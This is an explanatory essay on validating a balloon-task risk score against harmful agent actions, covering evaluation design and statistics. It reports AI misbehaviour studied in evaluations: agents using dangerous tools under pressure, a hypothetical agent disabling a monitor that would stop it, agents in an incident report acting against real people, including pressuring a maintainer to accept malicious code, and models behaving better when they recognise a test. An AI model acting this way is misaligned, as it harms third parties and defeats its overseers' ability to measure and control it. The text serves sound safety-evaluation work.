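Some evidence suggests that describing risk-taking and taking risks are distinct even inside a small model. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, combined two steering vectors to push questionnaire answers one way and play in the card and balloon tasks the other. This worked for 69 to 89 per cent of the combinations designed to do it, so games can reveal something that questionnaires miss. The study did not measure any harmful outcome, so it is unknown whether the games miss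 as much about agents.

Researchers could test this by giving a model the same gamble in three forms. The model would first choose between a sure payoff and a gamble, then turn over cards in a game with the same odds, and then work as an agent that could save an hour by running an untested script with a known chance of deleting files. If its choices agreed in the first two forms but changed in the third, the card game would have the same weakness as the questionnaire, which is that it doesn't predict what the model does as an agent.

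### Outcomes for a real test

To test whether a risk-taking score predicts harm, researchers need a setting where models act harmfully often enough to differ from each other, but no one gets hurt. PropensityBench, a 2025 benchmark, provides one. It gives a model a task and simulated tools, some safe and some dangerous, in four areas: cybersecurity, an AI's spread beyond its authorised systems, biological security and chemical security. It then puts the model under pressure, for example by making resources scarce or offering it more autonomy, and measures whether it uses a dangerous tool.

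Using dangerous tools under pressure is a much better criterion for a risk-taking score than another lottery, because it would cause harm if the tools were real. It is also a fair test, since pressure gives the model a reason to accept a danger it could otherwise avoid. A useful score should predict which models resort to dangerous tools as the pressure increases. A score that predicted only which models use them without pressure might just reflect differences in safety training.

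Researchers could also test whether scores predict that an agent will break its rules to protect its assigned goal. An agent told to keep a service running might, for example, disable a monitoring system that is about to stop it. It isn't obvious which models should do worse on this test. A bold model might disable the monitor because it accepts the chance of being caught, but a cautious one might do the same because it treats failing at its goal as the greater danger. Researchers would have to decide which loss the model is supposed to avoid before looking at the results. Otherwise they could count a correlation in either direction as a success.

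Testing whether a BART score predicts compliance with requests for plainly harmful information, as well as dangerous shortcuts, would help show what the score measures. If it predicted only the shortcuts, that would fit the idea that it measures willingness to take risks. If it predicted both equally well, the likelier explanation would be that some models have had more safety training than others, and a simple test of refusals might be enough without the BART.

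## Running a validation study for harmful outputs

No study seems to have tested whether pump counts predict harmful outputs, so an evaluator who wants to use them that way would have to run one. The steps, in order, are to state the decision, define the harm and how to score it, fix the version of the task, measure the score and the harm separately, analyse the results by a plan written beforehand, and test the prediction on new models.

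A validation study is a lot of work for a decision about one model. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that there is no shortcut to assessing agents, and that evaluators need to test them in realistic scenarios. Someone with a single model to assess should probably do that and skip the balloon task. A validation study makes sense if the task's score could later replace expensive tests of many other models.

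### The decision and the harm

Suppose the company must decide whether a person should approve each of the model's sessions on its servers. If approval costs $20 a session and would prevent a harm costing $50,000, it is worth paying for when harm occurs in more than 1 in 2,500 sessions. The study therefore has to predict the rate of harm per session for an agent with the tools it would have at work, accurately enough to show whether that rate is above 1 in 2,500.

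Choosing an easier outcome would be risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that benchmark performance doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour, and describes error-prone models that score about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

For this decision, a harmful output could be any command that deletes, changes or sends something outside the folders the model has permission to use. The evaluator must also decide whether failed attempts count. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on several safety benchmarks, including AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B came out safest, although it was among the weakest models on a test of scientific knowledge. It may have refused more often than the others, or failed more often. Recording attempts and completed harms separately would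 distinguish the two.

A poor scoring rule can also reward a model that makes no distinctions. Wang and colleagues also examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. An evaluator can catch such problems by trying the rule on imaginary agents that always refuse, always comply or act at random. An agent that refuses every job does no harm, so the study should also record how much useful work each model does.

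Deleting a temporary file and deleting the customer database shouldn't count equally. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. In this case, the evaluator could base the levels on the cost of repairing the damage.

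### Fixing the task and keeping the measurements apart

Before seeing any harm data, the evaluator next fixes everything about the balloon task that could change the score: the prompts, the number of balloons, the stated odds, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the scoring formula. Half the balloons should use swapped answer codes, to balance any habit of favouring one code. Fixing the task early is important because an evaluator who tried ten independent ways of scoring the game would have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one significant correlation by luck (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real scoring variants overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

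Each model should play the balloon game and do the server work in separate conversations, so that neither task affects the other. The people or software scoring the harm shouldn't know the pump counts. Both measurements should use the settings the company will use, and they are worth repeating with reasoning switched off if anyone might later switch it off to save money.

The written plan should specify one main correlation, the control variables, and the rule for leaving models out, because exclusions can change the result. Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 (95 per cent interval 0.17 to 0.97) with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) across 19 models, after controlling for general knowledge. The analysis left out two other models that had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would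 have been −0.22 to 0.90, which includes zero.

### How many models

A study's power is its chance of finding a significant correlation if there really is one of a given size. For 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent level, the required number of independent models is approximately

n = 3 + [2.80 / atanh(r)]²

Here r is the true correlation and atanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. After this transformation, the sampling error of a correlation roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84, for 80 per cent power.

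| Independent models | Smallest correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 18 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.49 |
| 56 | 0.37 |
| 85 | 0.30 |
| about 780 | 0.10 |

A study of 18 models would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only 22 per cent of the time. When it did, the observed correlation would be at least 0.47, because nothing smaller is significant with 18 models.

Small samples can also produce spurious correlations. In Wang and colleagues' first seven models, AgentHarm safety correlated at −0.64 with the ability to recognise harmless records in R-Judge, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. They then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

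Smaller samples are enough for some purposes. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares evaluation methods across 15 models and cites advice to use at least ten for this kind of comparison. With 15 models, the standard error of a rank correlation near zero is about 0.27, which is small enough to tell strong agreement from little or none. But scores on a balloon game are unlikely to correlate strongly with harm on a server, so a study of those scores needs many more models.

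Measurement noise further increases the number of models needed. If pump counts and harm rates both had a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.24, and the study would need about 134 models instead of 85.

### Brothers, sisters and checkpoints

All these numbers hold only if the models are independent, but models from one family share training data, methods and often the same starting weights. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), different GPT-5 versions' judgements of business ventures correlated at 0.80 to 0.97. Models from different families also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Sharing a provider or an architecture made their errors more alike.

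*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculates how much information is lost when models' judgements overlap. Five models judged the same software packages, and their answers correlated at about 0.52, so together they provided only as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.52) ≈ 1.6 independent judgements.

For a correlation between score and harm, the loss depends on how similar related models are on both measures. With n models in families of m, the effective number is roughly

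n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρₓ × ρᵧ]

where ρₓ is the correlation between family members' scores and ρᵧ the correlation between their harm rates. Suppose a study has 56 models in 14 families of four, and both correlations are 0.8. The effective number is 56/(1 + 3 × 0.64), or about 19, and the smallest detectable correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.60. Instead of guessing ρₓ and ρᵧ, the evaluator can calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole developers, as Wang and colleagues did.

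There may not be 85 independent models in the world that can do the server work. An evaluator can get more data by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on a small set of examples, or by using checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. These versions help answer a different question, as the following equation shows:

harm = a + B × (family's average score) + W × (model's score − family's average score) + error

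B describes differences between families, and W describes differences between versions within a family. A study with 40 fine-tuned versions of each of five models could estimate W quite precisely but would have only five data points for B. W is useful to a company that wants to know whether fine-tuning has made its own model more dangerous. An evaluator choosing between developers needs B, which could be zero even if W is large.

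Checkpoints require extra caution because neighbouring ones are nearly identical, and many things change steadily during training. If pump counts rise while harmful outputs become rarer, the two will correlate even if they are unrelated. Separate training runs with different data are more informative than many checkpoints from one run.

### What the score adds

The evaluator probably already knows how capable each model is and how often it refuses harmful requests. A pump count is worth collecting only if it improves on predictions made from capability and refusal rate.

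Suppose refusal training lowers both pumps and harm. The correlation between refusals and pumps is −0.6, the correlation between refusals and harm is −0.7, and the correlation between pumps and harm is 0.42. After controlling for refusals, the correlation between pumps and harm (called a partial correlation) is

[0.42 − (−0.6) × (−0.7)] / √[(1 − 0.36) × (1 − 0.49)] = 0

The score looks useful on its own but adds nothing to the prediction of harm from the refusal rate. If pumps and harm correlated at 0.5 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.08/0.571 = 0.14. Refusals alone would explain 49 per cent of the variance in harm, and adding pumps would raise this to 50 per cent, so most evaluators would probably not run a balloon game for so small a gain.

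By contrast, if capability raised pumps (correlation 0.5) and lowered harm (correlation −0.5), controlling for capability would turn a raw correlation of 0.05 between pumps and harm into a partial correlation of (0.05 + 0.25)/0.75 = 0.4.

The result depends on how reliably the evaluator measures the control. In the first example, a refusal test with a reliability of 0.7 would remove only part of the shared influence and leave a partial correlation of about 0.18. With enough models, this correlation would be statistically significant, even though the pump count adds no information beyond what a better refusal test would provide. The obvious remedy is a longer refusal test.

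*Safetywashing* (2024) recommends measuring how strongly safety benchmarks correlate with capability, since developers can raise some safety scores just by making models more capable. In Wang and colleagues' data, models with more general knowledge tended to do better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Because the direction can vary, the evaluator has to measure capability in the study itself and can't adjust for it with a figure from elsewhere.

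### When harm is rare

On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Its AI agents had been working on a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

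Ten in 122 is 8.2 per cent. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. The figures for individual models are less certain:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The five other models averaged about nine runs each. A model with no unsanctioned actions in nine runs could still have a true rate of 30 per cent, so there are too few runs to rank the five.

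The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from a sustained effort by a single agent. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 61 independent ones, the overall interval would be about 3.6 to 17.8 per cent. An evaluator should reset the environment between runs so that no agent can find what another left behind.

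The rate also depends on the setup. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

When harm is rare, a few runs give a very noisy estimate of each model's rate of harm, which weakens the observed correlation with any score. Suppose models cause harm in 2 per cent of runs on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point. With 100 runs per model, the reliability of the observed rates is about 0.34. A true correlation of 0.3 with a perfectly reliable score would then appear as 0.17, and the study would need about 255 models to detect it. With 1,000 runs per model, it would need about 102.

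Finding no harm is also weak evidence of a low rate. If n independent sessions produce no harmful outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95 per cent confidence). To show that a model's rate is below the company's threshold of 1 in 2,500, the evaluator would need about 7,500 sessions with no harmful outputs.

Testing more of the dangerous situations can reduce that number. Suppose 1 per cent of sessions involve a failing backup, and the model causes harm in 10 per cent of those but only 0.01 per cent of the rest. A random sample of 1,000 sessions would contain about one harmful output, while 1,000 sessions with a failing backup would contain about 100. The evaluator can then calculate the overall rate as 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1.1 in 1,000. This only works if the evaluator knows which situations are dangerous and how common they are at work.

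Even an accurate scorer can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and the scorer catches 77 per cent of those but flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag about 38 harmful outputs and 100 harmless ones. People should therefore read every flagged output, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many harmful ones the scorer missed.

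### Calibrating with known doses

Evaluators can check a test on models they have made more harmful by a known amount. Kaplan (2026) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* to measure whether further training changes a model's tendencies.

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. Kaplan then tested the models on subjects far from medicine. The test had 60 questions, each in six wordings. Half were about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than its task required, and half were about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. The test also included 35 plainly harmful requests.

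The main control was a model fine-tuned only on correct advice, because any fine-tuning can change a model. Even correct advice lowered Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests by 31 percentage points when its reasoning was off, and Llama's by 19 points. Without the control, these drops would have been wrongly attributed to the harmful content.

As a second control, every model answered everything twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers, so any difference had to be noise. Over 40 comparisons, the 95 per cent interval wrongly excluded zero twice on self-interest, once on accepting oversight and never on harmful requests, which is about what one would expect by chance.

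Kaplan also measured the errors of the language model that scored the answers. When the model rescored 600 answers, it gave the same label 98.5 per cent of the time. Its labels matched those of reviewers on 96 per cent of the answers that took a clear position, and on 71 of 72 replies to harmful requests. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because an AI assistant was the only reviewer for 40 of the 60 answers in the first check. For medical advice, the scorer labelled every known correct answer safe but identified only 77 per cent of the known harmful ones.

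The table gives the change in the percentage of acceptable answers on self-interest, compared with the same model trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama (has no reasoning mode) | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

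With reasoning on, the test could reliably detect a change of about 3 points in Qwen, but it found no change at a harmful share of 75 per cent. The same model changed by 30 points when its reasoning was off. About 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or piece of a word) were enough to hide most of this change. A company that approved the model with reasoning on and then switched reasoning off to save money would be using a much less safe model than the one it had tested.

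The smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 11 points for the other comparisons on self-interest and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests, so finding no change on harmful requests is only weak evidence that there was none. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers rather than the scorer, so asking more questions would help more than using a better scorer.

An evaluator could add the balloon game to this design. A useful pump count should stay the same when an unchanged model plays twice, and should change more after harmful training than after the same amount of harmless training. If the count fails either test, the evaluator can skip a large study. Passing both would show that the count responds to one kind of deliberate damage in two small models, which is evidence about W in the earlier equation but leaves B unknown.

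### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will have a misleadingly low harm rate in testing. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own conversations as tests or real use. The model classified as tests at least 98.9 per cent of records from each kind of traditional test, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations.

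If more capable models recognise tests more often and behave better in them, any score that rises with capability will seem to predict safety, even if it doesn't predict behaviour outside them. A model may also behave worse in a test than it would with real people, because it thinks the scenario is fictional. AISI can't yet say how far its agents believed this.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested isn't enough to show whether recognising a test changes its answers. Qwen did so on 11 to 15 per cent of Kaplan's questions in most conditions. After it read 100 harmful medical exchanges, the figure rose to 75 per cent, but its answers didn't measurably change. A model could also recognise a test without saying so.

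A better approach is to make the harm test hard to distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in these conversations as in real use.

Agents are harder to test this way because their commands have effects. Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the result of each command. This simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past command results and read-only network services. When a GPT-5.4 model tried to pick the real session from a real and a simulated one, it chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly chance. When the simulator lacked those aids, the figure fell to 11.6 per cent. The company in the example could replay its server sessions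 in the same way without giving an untested model access to the servers.

The balloon game will still look like a test. That matters less, provided the pump count predicts harm in sessions that don't.

### Prediction on new models

The study should end with an equation that the evaluator can apply to models that played no part in building it, for example:

log[h/(1 − h)] = a + b × pumps + c × refusals

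Here h is the harm rate per session. Suppose that, at a typical refusal rate, the equation predicts harm in 1 in 5,000 sessions for a model that pumps 20 times, and that every ten extra pumps double the odds. The model that pumps 40 times would then have a predicted rate of about 1 in 1,250. That is above the threshold of 1 in 2,500, so the company would require approval for that model but not for the others.

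The evaluator should fix a, b and c, write down predicted harm rates for new models, and only then measure the actual rates. Ideally the new models come from developers that weren't in the original study. Relations found in one set of models often change in another. For example, the correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks was −0.44 in 21 models, but Wang and colleagues found it was 0.07 in 19 further models.

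The predictions also need to be compared with a simple baseline. Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and fixed the predictions before looking at the rates in real use (though after the model's release). Across three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate than that baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half. Its worst prediction was 21 times too low.

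The pump count from the balloon task should be compared with past harm rates in the same way. If last year's harm rate for a developer's models predicts this year's rate as well as the pump count does, the developer doesn't need the pump count.

### After an update

A result may no longer apply after the developer updates the model or the company changes its system prompt, tools, filters or reasoning setting. Kaplan notes that providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the evaluator should rerun a fixed set of tests on a schedule rather than wait for an announcement.

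A changed pump count is a reason to measure harm again. An update could also affect harm without changing the pump count, so the evaluator should replay a sample of server sessions after each important update, even if the pump count stays the same. If the equation's predictions are repeatedly too high or repeatedly too low, it no longer fits, and the evaluator needs to estimate it again and then test it on more models.

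### What to report

Yu and colleagues found that 94 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed acknowledged uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer, and that only 34 per cent specified which risks they left out. They recommend calling a result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, since a harm rate on chosen prompts isn't the chance of harm in use. They also want exact records of the model and the scorer, because small changes to either can alter the result. For the server study, a reader would need:

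- the decision, and the harm rate at which it would change
- the definition of harm, the scoring instructions, and how often the scorer missed harm or raised a false alarm
- the exact model versions, dates, prompts, temperature, reasoning settings and tools
- every model tested, grouped by developer, with the reason for each exclusion
- the number of runs and harmful outputs for each model
- the correlation with and without controls, its interval, and the smallest correlation the study could have detected
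- the original plan and any departures from it
- the predictions for new models beside those of the simple rival
- the harms and settings that the study didn't cover

The table lists the main ways such a study can go wrong.

| Failure | How it shows in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few models | The correlation changes a lot when one model is left out | Add independent models |
| Related models counted as independent | The interval widens when whole developers are resampled | Report that wider interval and add developers |
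| Pumps only reflect refusal training or capability | The correlation vanishes after controlling for them | Use the refusal or capability measure instead |
| Harm is too rare | Most models have no harmful runs | Add runs, test more dangerous situations, and weight the results |
| Runs affect each other | Harmful runs share accounts or files, or occur close together | Reset the environment between runs |
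| Weak models look safe | Many attempts at harm but few completed | Score attempts separately |
| The scorer makes mistakes | Human readers reject many flags or find missed harm | Read all flagged outputs and a sample of the rest |
| An answering habit affects the score | Pump counts change when the answer codes are swapped | Use each assignment of codes equally often |
| One measurement influences the other | The correlation falls when they are in separate conversations | Keep them separate |
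| Reasoning hides harmful tendencies | Harm rises when reasoning is off | Test both settings and approve each separately |
| The model recognises the harm test | Harm rates differ between obvious tests and replayed sessions | Use replayed sessions for the main result |
| The equation no longer fits | Predictions for new models miss in one direction | Estimate it again and test it on further models |
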